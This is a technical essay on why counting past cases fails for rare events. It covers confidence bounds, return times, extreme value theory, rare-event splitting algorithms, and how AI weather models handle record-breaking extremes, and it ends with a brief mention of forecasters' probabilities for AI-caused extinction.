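At step 6, the measurement alone determines the answer. At step 9, when the forecast is neither certain nor close to climatology, the three forecasters' beliefs about the start matter a great deal. By step 12, the forecasters almost agree because of the stretching.

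Poincaré's method works only if the starting distribution is smooth, which excludes starts chosen with the die, and the system spreads distributions out. Ergodicity isn't enough to guarantee this spreading. The rule x → x + √2 mod 1 is ergodic, and every trajectory spends a quarter of its time below ¼. But the rule moves states around the interval without stretching it, so a range 0.001 wide stays that size and the forecasters' disagreement never fades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ergodic Hierarchy* (2011) ranks five such properties, with ergodicity as the weakest. The doubling map has the strongest, but the third, strong mixing, is enough to make smooth distributions spread out.

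For forecasts like the one at step nine, frequencies are still useful as evidence about the forecasters' beliefs. The forecasters can measure many known states with their instrument and count how often it reads too high or too low. If the errors are equally common across the range, the 70% forecast is the one to use. They can also count how often past 70% forecasts came true, as in recalibration. Either count could show that a forecaster's beliefs were wrong, though neither defines the probability of the next event.

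## Why does counting past cases fail for rare events?

A rare event has a small but positive probability, which could be estimated by counting cases in a long enough record. But for many rare events that people care about, all existing records are far too short.

### How many cases does a count need?

If an event has probability p in each of n independent cases, its observed frequency has a typical error of √(p(1 − p)/n), the same formula as for an ensemble of n members. Dividing this by p gives the typical error as a fraction of the true value:

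relative error = √((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np)

The approximation holds when p is small. Since np is the expected number of occurrences, the accuracy depends on how many times the event has occurred. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 occurrences, which takes about 100/p cases. More generally, *Rare Event Simulation* (2015) gives 1/(pδ²) as the number of cases required for a relative error of δ.

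| Probability per year | Years needed for an error of 10% | Chance that a 100-year record contains no case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | About 1,000 | 0.003% |
| 1 in 100 | About 10,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 100,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1 million | 99% |

A 100-year record can't give a frequency close to the true probability of a once-in-1,000-years flood, which is 0.1% a year. About 90% of such records contain no flood of that size, so the frequency is zero. The rest contain at least one, so the frequency is at least 1%, ten times the true probability.

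The same estimate can have a small absolute error but a large error relative to the probability. *Practical rare event sampling for extreme mesoscale weather* (2019) gives the example of 100 simulations of an event with a probability of 1%. The typical error is one percentage point, which is smaller than the five points for 100 tosses of a fair coin but as large as the probability itself. The relative error usually matters more for decisions. If a flood would cost £100 million, a probability of 0.1% a year means an average loss of £100,000 a year, while 1% means £1 million.

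Model runs have the same problem. A 50-member ensemble contains no case of a 1% event about 60% of the time, since 0.99⁵⁰ is 0.605. If one member shows the event, counting members gives an estimated probability of 2%. A forecaster would need about 300 members to reduce the chance of missing the event to 5%. *Rare event computation in deterministic chaotic systems using genealogical particle analysis* (2015) uses the error formula to argue that running a model many times is an inefficient way to estimate small probabilities.

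### What can we learn from a record with no cases?

When an event hasn't occurred in n cases, we can still rule out large probabilities. The chance of n cases without an event is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives:

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, so p ≈ 3/n

If the true probability p were above 3/n, a record with no cases would come up less than 5% of the time, so statisticians call 3/n an upper 95% confidence bound. This doesn't mean p has a 95% chance of being below 3/n, because that would also depend on what we believed about p beforehand.

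Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), when keyhole surgery was spreading and some surgeons were reporting no deaths. After 60 operations without a death, a surgeon can rule out only a risk of death above 5%.

A bound of 3/n can be far above any plausible value. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent, a substance that doctors give patients before a scan. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and the new one has caused none in 167. The bound for the new agent is 3/167, or 1.8%, 12 times the old agent's known risk. The 167 patients are also weak evidence that the new agent is safer, because the old agent would cause no serious reactions in a group that size 78% of the time. Doctors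 would need about 2,000 patients without a reaction before the bound fell to the old agent's risk.

The bound can also mislead people who use it as an estimate. A daughter of one of the three statisticians was the first baby to test positive in a trial screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The disorder affects about one baby in 250,000. The chance that she had it depended on the test's false positive rate, but the test had never given a false positive before.

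| Assumed rate of false positives | Chance that the baby has the disorder |
|---|---|
| Zero, the observed frequency | 100% |
| 1 in 14,000, an estimate that also uses expert knowledge of the test | About 5% |
| 3 in 13,000, the upper bound | About 2% |

Assuming the highest plausible rate of false positives gives the lowest estimate of the baby's risk, even though the assumption seems cautious. Winkler and colleagues therefore recommend using all the available information about the rate instead of a worst case.

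### How long is the wait between cases?

In a deterministic system, the invariant measure determines the average wait between cases of an event. Let A be the set of states in which the event happens, and μ(A) its probability under an ergodic invariant measure. By Kac's lemma, a trajectory that starts in A takes an average of 1/μ(A) steps to return.

*The prediction of future from the past* (Cecconi, Cencini and colleagues, 2012) derives the average time between visits to a region A. If a trajectory visits A on N of T steps, the gaps between visits add up to about T, so the average gap is about T/N. By the ergodic theorem, N/T approaches μ(A), the probability of A, so the average gap approaches 1/μ(A). For example, the doubling map's state is below 2⁻¹⁰ with probability 1/1,024, so visits to this region are 1,024 steps apart on average.

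Individual waits vary widely around this average. Freitas, Freitas and Todd (2010), in *Extremal Index, Hitting Time Statistics and periodicity*, note that in many mixing systems the time to enter a small region around almost any point has an exponential distribution. If the average wait is W, the chance that the event has not occurred by time t is then e^(−t/W). An event that occurs once in 1,000 years on average has a 37% chance of not occurring in 1,000 years and a 5% chance of not occurring in 3,000, which matches the 3/n rule.

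### Why rare events cluster

The region from 0 to 2⁻¹⁰ is one of the exceptions, because visits to it come in clusters. If the state is in the lower half of this region, doubling it gives another state in the region. If it is in the upper half, doubling takes it out. So half of all visits are followed immediately by another visit, and the average cluster has two visits:

1 × ½ + 2 × ¼ + 3 × ⅛ + … = 2

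Kac's lemma still holds, and the average wait is still 1,024 steps. Half of the waits last one step, so the others must average 2,047 steps.

The clusters occur because 0 is a fixed point of the map, so a state just above it moves away slowly. Other periodic points have a weaker effect. Near a point that repeats every q steps, the chance that a visit is followed by another q steps later is 1/2^q. For the point 1/3, which repeats every two steps, the chance is a quarter. According to *Extreme Value Laws for dynamical systems with countable extremal sets* (Azevedo, Freitas and colleagues, 2016), visits near a single point in maps like this one cluster if that point is periodic and not otherwise. Visits can also cluster if the event covers several regions on one trajectory. If the event is being very close to either 0.137 or 0.274, for example, a visit near 0.137 often leads to one near 0.274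 at the next step.

Clustering means that a record contains less information than its length suggests. Keller and Liverani (2008), in *Rare events, escape rates and quasistationarity*, calculate how fast the share of trajectories that have avoided a small interval shrinks. For an interval at 0, this happens at half the speed that its length would suggest. Three results for independent cases therefore change:

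| | Independent cases | Visits to a small region next to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of no visit in 1,024 steps, if p = 1/1,024 | 37% | 61% |
| Upper bound after n steps without a visit | 3/n | 6/n |
| Steps needed for an error of 10% | 100/p | 300/p |

The last row triples because the number of visits varies with both the number of clusters and their sizes. Very hot days also cluster, so five in one heatwave are much weaker evidence about how often such days occur than five in different summers.

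### Why the past offers no identical cases

Instead of counting how often an event occurs, a forecaster could look for a past state like today's and see what followed. In a deterministic system, an identical past state would give a perfect forecast. But a deterministic system that returned exactly to an earlier state would repeat the same sequence forever, so one that doesn't repeat itself never provides an identical case. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell made this objection in the 19th century, writing that "nothing ever happens twice" in a world like ours.

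The forecaster can instead look for a near match, which meteorologists call an analogue. In 1969, Lorenz searched five years of twice-daily weather maps of the Northern Hemisphere and found many mediocre analogues but no good ones.

Kac's lemma shows why good matches are so rare. Let D be the dimension of the attractor, which measures how many numbers a forecaster effectively needs to specify a state on it. The probability of being within a small distance ε of a given state is roughly proportional to ε^D. If each variable has a range of about L, the average wait for a match, and so the number of past states that a record needs, is roughly:

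(L/ε)^D

| Dimension D | Past states needed for a match within 10% of the range | Within 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1 million |
| 6 | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| 33 | 10³³ | 10⁶⁶ |

Analogues work well for the doubling map, whose attractor has dimension 1. About one state in 500 lies within 0.001 of today's state, so a record of 5,000 steps contains about ten analogues.

Van Den Dool (1994), in *Searching for analogues, how long must we wait?*, estimated that it would take about 10³⁰ years of records, or about 10²⁰ times the age of the universe, to find two weather patterns that match over an area as large as the Northern Hemisphere. He counted two patterns as a match if they differed by no more than the observational errors of the time. The table suggests that an effective dimension of only about 33 could produce such a wait, because two maps a day for 10³⁰ years provide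 about 10³³ states, enough for a 10% match in that many dimensions.

Cecconi and colleagues argue that the main obstacle to forecasting from records is the number of dimensions, and that chaos matters much less. A set of oscillators that never quite repeat isn't chaotic, yet the wait for a match still grows exponentially with the number of oscillators. The team also tested a version of Lorenz 96 without the small, fast variables. With their settings, the attractor had a dimension of 6.6 with 20 variables but only 3.1 with 21. Ten million past states weren't enough to find a match within 1% for the 20-variable system, while the 21-variable system needed far fewer. This reversal is peculiar to those settings, but it shows that the number of variables can be a poor guide to how hard it is to find a match.

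Some complicated systems have few effective dimensions at the scale that matters. Tides involve turbulence and many small waves, but the water level at a port has an effective dimension of about three or four. In the 19th century, Lord Kelvin and George Darwin predicted tides by fitting 10 or 20 regular cycles to past measurements. Van Den Dool noted that past weather matching the present is much easier to find for a small area, or when comparing only two or three broad features of a map.

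### Why AI models need only decades of data

AI weather models forecast well after training on about 40 years of data. This doesn't contradict the estimate of 10³⁰ years, which applies to forecasting by finding a past match for the present weather. Hassanzadeh and colleagues explain that a neural network instead fits a smooth rule for predicting the next state from the present one.

For example, suppose a forecaster doesn't know the doubling map and has seen only two cases, 0.10 followed by 0.20 and 0.30 followed by 0.60. Today's state is 0.137. The nearest past case is 0.10, so forecasting by analogue gives 0.20. A straight line through the two cases gives 0.274, the correct value.

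The advantage grows with the number of variables. A linear rule that predicts one variable from 33 others has 34 unknown coefficients, so 34 suitable cases are enough to find them, whereas finding a match within 10% takes 10³³ cases. The atmosphere's rule isn't linear, and a neural network has far more coefficients, but each past case still helps determine the forecast for many states that are not close to it.

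Hassanzadeh and colleagues give other reasons. A network can learn about an event in one region from similar events elsewhere, and coarse data remove some of the fast error growth that makes forecasting hard. Beucler and colleagues point out that the 40 years of training data come from reanalyses, which combine observations with a physical model, so the AI models depend indirectly on known equations.

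*Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models* (2026) tests whether two of these models, Aurora and SFNO, merely replay weather from their training data. The researchers started each model from random noise and ran it for a year. For each simulated state, they compared the distances to the most similar and second most similar training states. A copied state would be much closer to one training state than to any other, but the two distances stayed almost equal throughout the year. This is evidence against simple copying, though it doesn't show that the models have learned the right rule.

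A smooth rule can also forecast states outside the record. The straight line correctly forecasts 0.90 from 0.45, even though the forecaster has never seen a state above 0.60. But it forecasts 1.10 from 0.55, instead of the correct 0.10, because neither past case showed the cut at one half.

The evidence is similarly mixed on whether AI weather models can forecast events more extreme than any in their records. Hassanzadeh and colleagues list unprecedented extremes among these models' known failures. *Beyond the record* tested ensembles instead of single forecasts. It found that the AI models' advantage over ECMWF's conventional ensemble in forecasting heat grew as temperatures rose further above the old record, partly because the conventional ensemble predicted such extremes too often. For wind, the advantage shrank. The study couldn't use a count of past temperatures for comparison, because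 such a count gives any temperature above the record a probability of zero.

### When conditions change during the record

Using more years of data reduces sampling error, but it may include years when the event had a different probability. If the climate were stable and the years independent, each of 44 years would be equally likely to be the hottest, so the last would have a 1 in 44 chance of setting a record. *Beyond the record* cites research showing that heat records over land are now broken several times more often than they would be in a stable climate.

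Suppose the annual probability of an event has risen steadily from 0.1% to 1% over the last century, and we want to know what it is now.

| Years counted | Average probability over those years | Chance that they contain no event |
|---|---|---|
| Last 20 | 0.91% | 83% |
| Last 100 | 0.55% | 58% |
| Last 200, if it was 0.1% throughout the earlier century | 0.33% | 52% |

The short record covers years similar to the present but probably contains no events. The longer records are more likely to contain one, but the event's average probability over those years is further from the present 1%. Even over thousands of centuries exactly like the last one, the frequency would settle at 0.55% rather than 1%.

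A forecaster can correct for the change by assuming a trend, but a trend is even harder to estimate from so few events than an average. *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate* (2025) notes that AI models that learn from past weather have the same problem.

### Which past cases should we count?

Even in an unchanging world, a frequency depends on which cases we group together. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Suppose we want to know a town's chance of flooding this spring. It is an El Niño year, when the tropical Pacific is unusually warm, and there is heavy snow in the mountains.

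| Past years counted | Number of years | Floods | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years | 100 | 4 | 4% |
| El Niño years | 25 | 3 | 12% |
| El Niño years with heavy snow | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| Years identical to this one | 0 | 0 | None |

Each narrower group resembles this year more closely but contains fewer cases, so its frequency is less accurate. A record of a million years would remove most of the sampling error, but the frequencies could still differ between groups, with each correct for its own group. An insurer setting one price for every year might want the frequency from the broadest group, while the mayor deciding whether to order sandbags this week needs one that accounts for the snow.

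El Niño forecasters face this choice when they select similar past years. *Why Past ENSO Cases Aren’t the Key to Predicting the Current Case*, an article on the US government website Climate.gov, describes six past cases that were chosen for their similarity to the current one but then developed very differently. It argues that any rule for selecting cases ignores some relevant information.

The same question arises with the contrast agent. Doctors could count only the 167 patients who received the new agent, or treat both agents as members of one group. Winkler and colleagues use a compromise, counting the old agent's record as a certain number of extra patients with the old risk of 0.15%. If it counts as 28 patients, the estimated risk of the new agent is 0.022%. If it counts as 5,000, the estimate is 0.145%. The choice of number depends on how similar the two agents are, and doctors have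 to judge that from chemistry and medicine because the 167 patients provide almost no evidence about it.

The narrowest possible group of cases contains only those with exactly the same state. In a deterministic system, these all have the same outcome, so the frequency within the group can only be 0% or 100%, and if the system never repeats itself, there are no past cases to count. Any frequency between 0% and 100% comes from grouping together states that differ in ways the forecaster can't measure or has chosen to ignore.

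## How can the probability of a rare event be estimated and checked without counting cases?

When a record contains no case of an event, a forecaster can estimate its probability by extrapolating from smaller events of the same kind or by simulating the event with a model. Extrapolation relies on an assumption about the shape of the distribution, and simulation relies on the model's equations.

### Extrapolating from smaller extremes

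Extreme value theory describes the largest value in each block of time, such as the rainfall on the wettest day of each year. Suppose many independent values come from the same distribution. As their number grows, the distribution of the largest one, after shifting and rescaling, can settle into only one family of curves, if it settles at all. Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett identified this family in 1928, and Boris Gnedenko completed the proof in 1943. Statisticians now write it as the generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution:

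G(z) = exp{−[1 + ξ(z − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

G(z) is the probability that the year's maximum is at most z, for values of z that make the square bracket positive. The location μ is roughly where the maxima lie, and the scale σ measures how much they vary. The shape parameter ξ controls the most extreme values. If ξ is negative, the maxima have an upper limit of μ − σ/ξ. If ξ is zero, there is no limit and the formula becomes exp{−e^(−(z − μ)/σ)}, so the chance of exceeding a high level falls exponentially as the level rises. If ξ is positive, that chance falls much more slowly.

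The T-year return level is the value that the annual maximum exceeds with probability 1/T. Setting G(z) equal to 1 − 1/T and solving for z gives:

z = μ + (σ/ξ)[(−ln(1 − 1/T))^(−ξ) − 1]

The table applies this to a town where μ is 50 mm of rain in a day and σ is 10 mm.

| Return period | ξ = −0.2 | ξ = 0 | ξ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 68 mm | 73 mm | 78 mm |
| 100 years | 80 mm | 96 mm | 125 mm |
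| 1,000 years | 87 mm | 119 mm | 199 mm |
| 10,000 years | 92 mm | 142 mm | 315 mm |
| Upper limit | 100 mm | None | None |

The three curves are close at ten years, where a century of data can test them, but at 10,000 years the highest level is more than three times the lowest. A century of annual maxima typically leaves ξ uncertain by about ±0.1, so the data may not even show whether an upper limit exists.

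The method also assumes that each block is long enough for the theorem to be a good approximation, and that every year's maximum comes from the same distribution or from one whose trend the forecaster has modelled correctly. Above all, the largest events must continue the pattern of the smaller ones. If ordinary storms produce the annual maximum in most years but a hurricane produces it once a century, a fit to 50 years of data without a hurricane describes only the ordinary storms.

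### The heatwave of 2021

In late June 2021, a heatwave in western North America broke local records by several degrees. The village of Lytton in British Columbia reached 49.6°C, 4.6°C above Canada's previous record. In *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast of the US and Canada in June 2021*, Philip, Kew and colleagues (2022) fitted GEV distributions to the temperature of the region's hottest day each year, letting the location parameter shift as the planet warmed.

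The fit to the years before 2021 had a negative shape parameter, which means the distribution had an upper limit. Even for the warmer climate of 2021, that limit was below the temperature the region reached that year, so the fit gave the heatwave a probability of zero. When Philip and colleagues assumed that the heatwave came from the same distribution as earlier ones and included it in the fit, they estimated that such an event would happen about once in 1,000 years. This estimate is hard to interpret because they chose to study the region after the heatwave had happened there.

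They left open whether the heatwave was extremely bad luck or whether some process, such as dry soil adding to the heat, had made it much more likely than past data implied. Extreme value theory can't distinguish these explanations because its formula doesn't include physical processes.

A climate model allows a cleaner test, because researchers can run it long enough to find the true return periods. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) fitted the generalized Pareto distribution, which is related to the GEV and describes all values above a high threshold, to each of 100 sets of 400 simulated summers. The true return periods lay within the range of the fits even for the rarest heatwaves, but the fits varied so much from one set of summers to another that no single fit was reliable.

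### Reaching a rare event in stages

If a forecaster has a model, splitting can produce rare events with far fewer runs than ordinary simulation. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* describes the basic idea, which is to set a series of levels leading to the event and estimate separately the probability of reaching each level from the one before. For a flood, the levels could be heights of the river:

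1. Run the model 1,000 times.
2. Keep the runs that come nearest to the event, e.g. the 100 or so in which the river passes the first level, and stop the others.
3. Copy the surviving runs until there are 1,000 again, and change the state of each copy very slightly.
4. Give each copy a tenth of the weight that its original had, so that the copying doesn't inflate the final probability.
5. Continue the runs and repeat the process at the next level.

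Suppose an event has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and a forecaster divides the path to it into six stages, each with a probability of 0.1. With 1,000 runs per stage, the relative sampling error of each stage is √(0.9/(1,000 × 0.1)), or 9.5%. Independent errors add as squares, so the error of the product is:

√6 × 9.5% ≈ 23%

This takes 6,000 runs. In that many runs, ordinary simulation would produce 0.006 events on average, and it would need about 18 million runs to reach an error of 23%.

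The calculation is for an ideal case in which every stage starts with a fresh, independent sample. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, proved that the estimate is then correct on average, even if the program chooses the levels as it runs. In practice, the copies share their history. If most of the final floods descend from three of the original runs, they contain much less information than the same number of independent floods would.

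### Why the copies need chaos

Two identical copies of a run in a deterministic model would stay identical, so step 3 introduces small changes. These changes matter only because of sensitive dependence, which makes the copies drift apart and reach the event in different ways, or miss it.

Finkel (2026), in *Routes to rare events with optimally timed perturbations*, works out the best moment to make these changes. His example is the tent map, which doubles the lower half of the interval like the doubling map but flips the upper half over. The event is a state within 2⁻⁹ of 1, and the changes are about 2⁻¹⁴ in size. Since differences double at every step, a change made five steps before the event grows to 2⁻⁹, exactly the size of the target:

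steps = log₂(2⁻⁹/2⁻¹⁴) = 14 − 9 = 5

If the forecaster makes the change only one step before the event, the copies are nearly identical and add almost no information, but if the change comes ten steps before, most copies don't produce the event. The formula for the forecast horizon describes this timing, with the size of the event in place of the tolerance. Finkel took 128 events from a long simulation and made 16 copies of each, and the estimates from changes made five steps before the event had no scatter.

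The tent map is unusually simple because its errors always grow at the same rate. For a map whose slope varies, the best moment differs between events. Finkel suggests choosing the moment that gives the greatest variety among the copies that still produce the event.

### Heatwaves that last a season or a week

*Computation of extreme heat waves in climate models* (Ragone, Wouters and Bouchet, 2017) was the first study to apply a rare-event algorithm of this kind to a climate model. It used PlaSim, a simplified model with about 100,000 variables, to study 90-day average temperatures over Western Europe. At regular intervals, the algorithm copied the runs that had been hot and stopped those that had been cool.

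An ordinary simulation of 1,000 years contained only one 90-day period more than 2°C warmer than average. One experiment with the algorithm produced several hundred such periods with a fraction of the computation. Ragone and colleagues combined six experiments, each equivalent to about 182 years of simulation, to estimate return periods of one million to ten million years.

Copying the runs that are already hot works for a whole season, because a hot first month raises the season's average. It fails for a week-long heatwave, which can begin with a weather pattern that isn't yet hot. Lancelin and colleagues tried the standard method on such heatwaves in PlaSim. The estimated temperatures stopped rising beyond a return period of about 100 years, which falsely suggested that heatwaves had an upper limit. A forecaster would have had no warning of this error without a much longer simulation for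 comparison.

They solved this by using forecasts to choose which runs to copy. They trained an AI model on 100 years of PlaSim's weather and started 400 PlaSim runs on 2 July to study heatwaves in the first week of August. Once the runs had diverged, the AI model made 100 quick forecasts from each run every five days, and the program copied the runs with the hottest average forecast for the target week.

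| Method | What happened |
|---|---|
| 400 ordinary runs | Accurate up to about 50 years |
| 400 runs, copying those already hot | Levelled off after about 100 years |
| 400 runs, copying those with hot forecasts | Accurate up to 50,000 years |
| 50,000 runs of the AI model alone | Wrong even for events expected every few decades |

The last two rows show why it matters whether the AI model selects runs or simulates the heatwaves. If it only selects which runs to copy, its errors make the search less efficient, but the weights correct for the selection and PlaSim still simulates every heatwave. Errors in heatwaves that the AI model simulates directly affect the estimated probabilities. PlaSim's own errors also affect them, and Lancelin and colleagues don't address how closely its rare heatwaves match real ones.

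Some researchers nevertheless apply these methods inside AI models, because the models need so little computation. *Conditional Tropical Cyclogenesis Rates via Rare-Event Sampling in a Neural Weather Emulator* (2026) uses one that makes a 15-day forecast in about 15 seconds on a single processor. The model adds random noise at every step, so copies that start from the same state separate. This could be an important advantage, since Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that tiny differences grow too slowly in many AI weather models.

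*Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) uses an AI imitation of a climate model to study extreme heat. Ordinary sampling produced an example of the most extreme event in only 2 of 16 attempts. In the same study, multiplying the separate probabilities of very hot air and very dry air would have underestimated how often they occur together by a factor of 31, and by a factor of about 1,400 for the rarest events, because heat and dryness are not independent.

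Researchers can also search for an extreme event directly. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) started their model from the weather before Hurricane Fiona of 2022 and made small changes to it until the model produced a storm like Hurricane Sandy, which struck the US East Coast in 2012, but with a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. Emergency planners can use such a storm as a test case, but the search has no weights, so it can't be used to estimate the storm's probability.

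### Can AI models forecast storms stronger than any they have seen?

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested this by removing strong storms from the training data of an AI weather model called FourCastNet. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. They prepared five training sets and trained five networks on each:

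| Training data, 1979–2015 | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Everything | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter removed, but no strong storms | About the same |
| All tropical storms of roughly Category 3 to 5 removed | Far too weak |
| Strong storms removed only from the Western Pacific | Some skill for storms there |
| Strong storms removed only from the North Atlantic | Some skill for storms there |

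The tests covered 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. In the data, a storm of this strength has a central pressure below about 970 hPa, but the networks trained without strong tropical storms rarely forecast a pressure below 980 hPa. When they started from a storm stronger than any in their training data, they forecast that it would weaken. Yet they forecast ordinary global weather as well as the other networks did, so average scores would not have revealed the problem.

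The design makes this strong evidence. Squared-error training can blur extremes, but it would blur them in all 25 networks. The random removal shows that the smaller amount of data wasn't responsible either. The failing networks lacked examples of strong storms in the tropics. Their training data included equally low pressures in storms outside the tropics, but those storms get their energy differently and didn't help.

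The results for single ocean basins are more encouraging, because the training data may include similar storms from other regions even when a storm is new to one region. GraphCast's good forecast of Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024 may be a real-world example of this. Sun and colleagues expect their findings to apply to other AI models, but they tested only FourCastNet.

Later models forecast cyclones much better. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared AI ensembles with ECMWF's conventional one. For about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, Google's WeatherNext 2 gave a higher probability than ECMWF's ensemble to the places where the storm went, but the peak winds it forecast were still too weak. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a version that Google also trained on a database of observed cyclones. This version predicts cyclone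 strength better than a specialized regional model. Neither result contradicts the experiment with FourCastNet, since these models had strong storms in their training data.

### Record-breaking weather

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) looked at real events beyond the training data. They found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind between 1979 and 2017 for each month at each land point on a global grid. Weather in 2020 broke these records in 162,751 cases for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind. They then compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution run.

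The AI models were mostly more accurate than HRES across all the weather of 2020, but HRES had smaller errors on record-breaking events at nearly all lead times, especially in the first few days. The AI models also predicted too few records, and the further a temperature rose above the old record, the more they underestimated it. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme values in their training data, and that AI ensembles probably have the same problem.

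Someone who issued warnings from one of these AI forecasts alone would miss many records. But a cap may not cause these errors, because the three models estimate a mean, which usually lies below a record. Suppose a forecaster knows that tomorrow's temperature follows a bell curve with a mean of 35°C, and the record is 39°C. If the temperature breaks the record, the ideal mean forecast is at least 4°C too low, and if it breaks the record by 2°C, the forecast is 6°C too low. The error grows with the margin, as Zhang and colleagues found, even though this forecaster has no difficulty with extrapolation.

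### The forecaster's dilemma

Choosing test cases by their outcomes causes a more general problem, which Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2017) named in *Forecaster's Dilemma*. Suppose the true chance of record heat is 10% every day. An honest forecaster announces 10%, and an alarmist announces 90%. The table gives their logarithmic scores (lower is better).

| Forecast | Score on days with record heat | Average score on all days |
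|---|---|---|
| Honest, 10% | 3.32 | 0.47 |
| Alarmist, 90% | 0.15 | 3.00 |

After a disaster, newspapers and inquiries tend to ask who predicted it, which amounts to judging forecasters only on the cases in which disaster struck. A forecaster who expects to be judged this way does best by always predicting disaster. Lerch and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold in advance and scoring every case, including those in which nothing happened. A proper score can still concentrate on extremes. For example, we can treat all temperatures below 39°C as if they were 39°C, in both the forecast and the observation, and then calculate the CRPS as usual, which still penalizes false alarms.

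Zhang and colleagues knew of the dilemma and ran further tests. When they selected cases in which both HRES and GraphCast had forecast a record, HRES still did better. But Zhang and colleagues had judged each model against the dataset closest to it. *Beyond the record* compared the same models against common datasets. For temperature records two days ahead, the AI models had smaller errors against ERA5, while HRES had smaller errors against ECMWF's operational analysis. For the strength of record winds, HRES was better against both.

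*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) found that the models contain similar amounts of information about extremes, and their rankings differ mainly because some scores penalize missed events more while others penalize false alarms more. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applied the same statistical correction to every model before scoring. After this correction, the AI models were more informative in most settings, even for record-breaking events.

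AI ensembles don't seem to have the same problem with heat. Wessel and colleagues found that 39–45% of heat records in 2022 were hotter than every member of ECMWF's conventional ensemble had forecast, compared with only 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. At weather stations, whose readings none of the AI models had trained on directly, the difference was smaller but in the same direction.

A system can also score well over all cases but forecast the events themselves poorly. For heat far above the old records, *Beyond the record* found that WeatherNext 2's tail score two days ahead was 61% better than the conventional ensemble's, but its CRPS was 18% worse on the 28 occasions when such heat occurred. The tail score was better because WeatherNext 2 had given such heat less probability in the many cases when it didn't occur. Avoiding false alarms is valuable, but 28 cases, many probably from the same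 few heatwaves, are too few to show which system would give better warning of the next heatwave.

### How many cases does a check need?

Suppose one forecaster gives an event a probability of 1 in 1,000 and another says 1 in 10,000. Each time the event happens, the odds in favour of the first forecaster are multiplied by 10. Each time it doesn't, they fall by about 0.09%. If 1 in 1,000 is correct, the logarithm of the odds rises on average by:

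0.001 × ln 10 + 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.9999) ≈ 0.0014 per case

Odds of 20 to 1 have a logarithm of about 3, so the expected evidence reaches this level after about 2,100 cases. Even then, a lot depends on luck:

| Events in 2,100 cases | Chance of this number if 1 in 1,000 is correct | Odds in favour of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | About 1 to 7 |
| 1 | 26% | 1.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 27% | 15 to 1 |
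| 3 or more | 35% | At least 150 to 1 |

In almost two thirds of such tests, the odds would still be below 20 to 1, and in one in eight they would favour the wrong forecaster. If the correct probability is 1 in 10,000, the expected evidence reaches 20 to 1 after about 4,500 cases.

Collecting 2,100 cases of yearly floods on one river would take 2,100 years. A hundred rivers could supply that many in 21 years, but only if their floods are independent and the forecasters use the same method for all the rivers. Weather forecasters collect cases much faster, from thousands of places every day, although a single heatwave may account for hundreds of those cases.

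The observations must also be good enough to show whether the event happened. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in ECMWF's operational analysis, but only 317,268 appeared in both.

### What an average score cannot detect

Collecting more cases would not fully solve the problem of checking a forecast's far tail. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved in *Why Scoring Functions Cannot Assess Tail Properties* that no proper scoring rule can reliably distinguish forecasts with different tail shapes, such as different values of the shape parameter ξ.

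For example, suppose the true chance that a flood is higher than x metres is 10⁻ˣ. A forecaster mixes this distribution with one part in a million of another, under which the chance is 1/x for any height above one metre.

| Height | True probability | Second forecaster's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 metres | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 6 metres | 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 860,000 |
| 10 metres | 1 in 10 billion | About 1 in 10 million |

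The second forecaster overestimates the chance of a 10-metre flood about a thousandfold, but the two forecasters' probabilities for any event differ by at most one in a million, so their average scores are almost the same. Reducing the weight of the mixed-in distribution brings the scores as close as we like, but the tail keeps its new shape. With enough cases, a scoring rule can still compare probabilities for a level chosen in advance, such as 6 metres, but it can't confirm that a forecaster has the right tail above the highest observed flood.

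### Probabilities of an AI catastrophe

These difficulties are greatest for events that have never happened, such as human extinction caused by AI. In a 2022 forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median probability of this by 2100 was 3% among specialists and 0.38% among "superforecasters", people with excellent records on ordinary questions.

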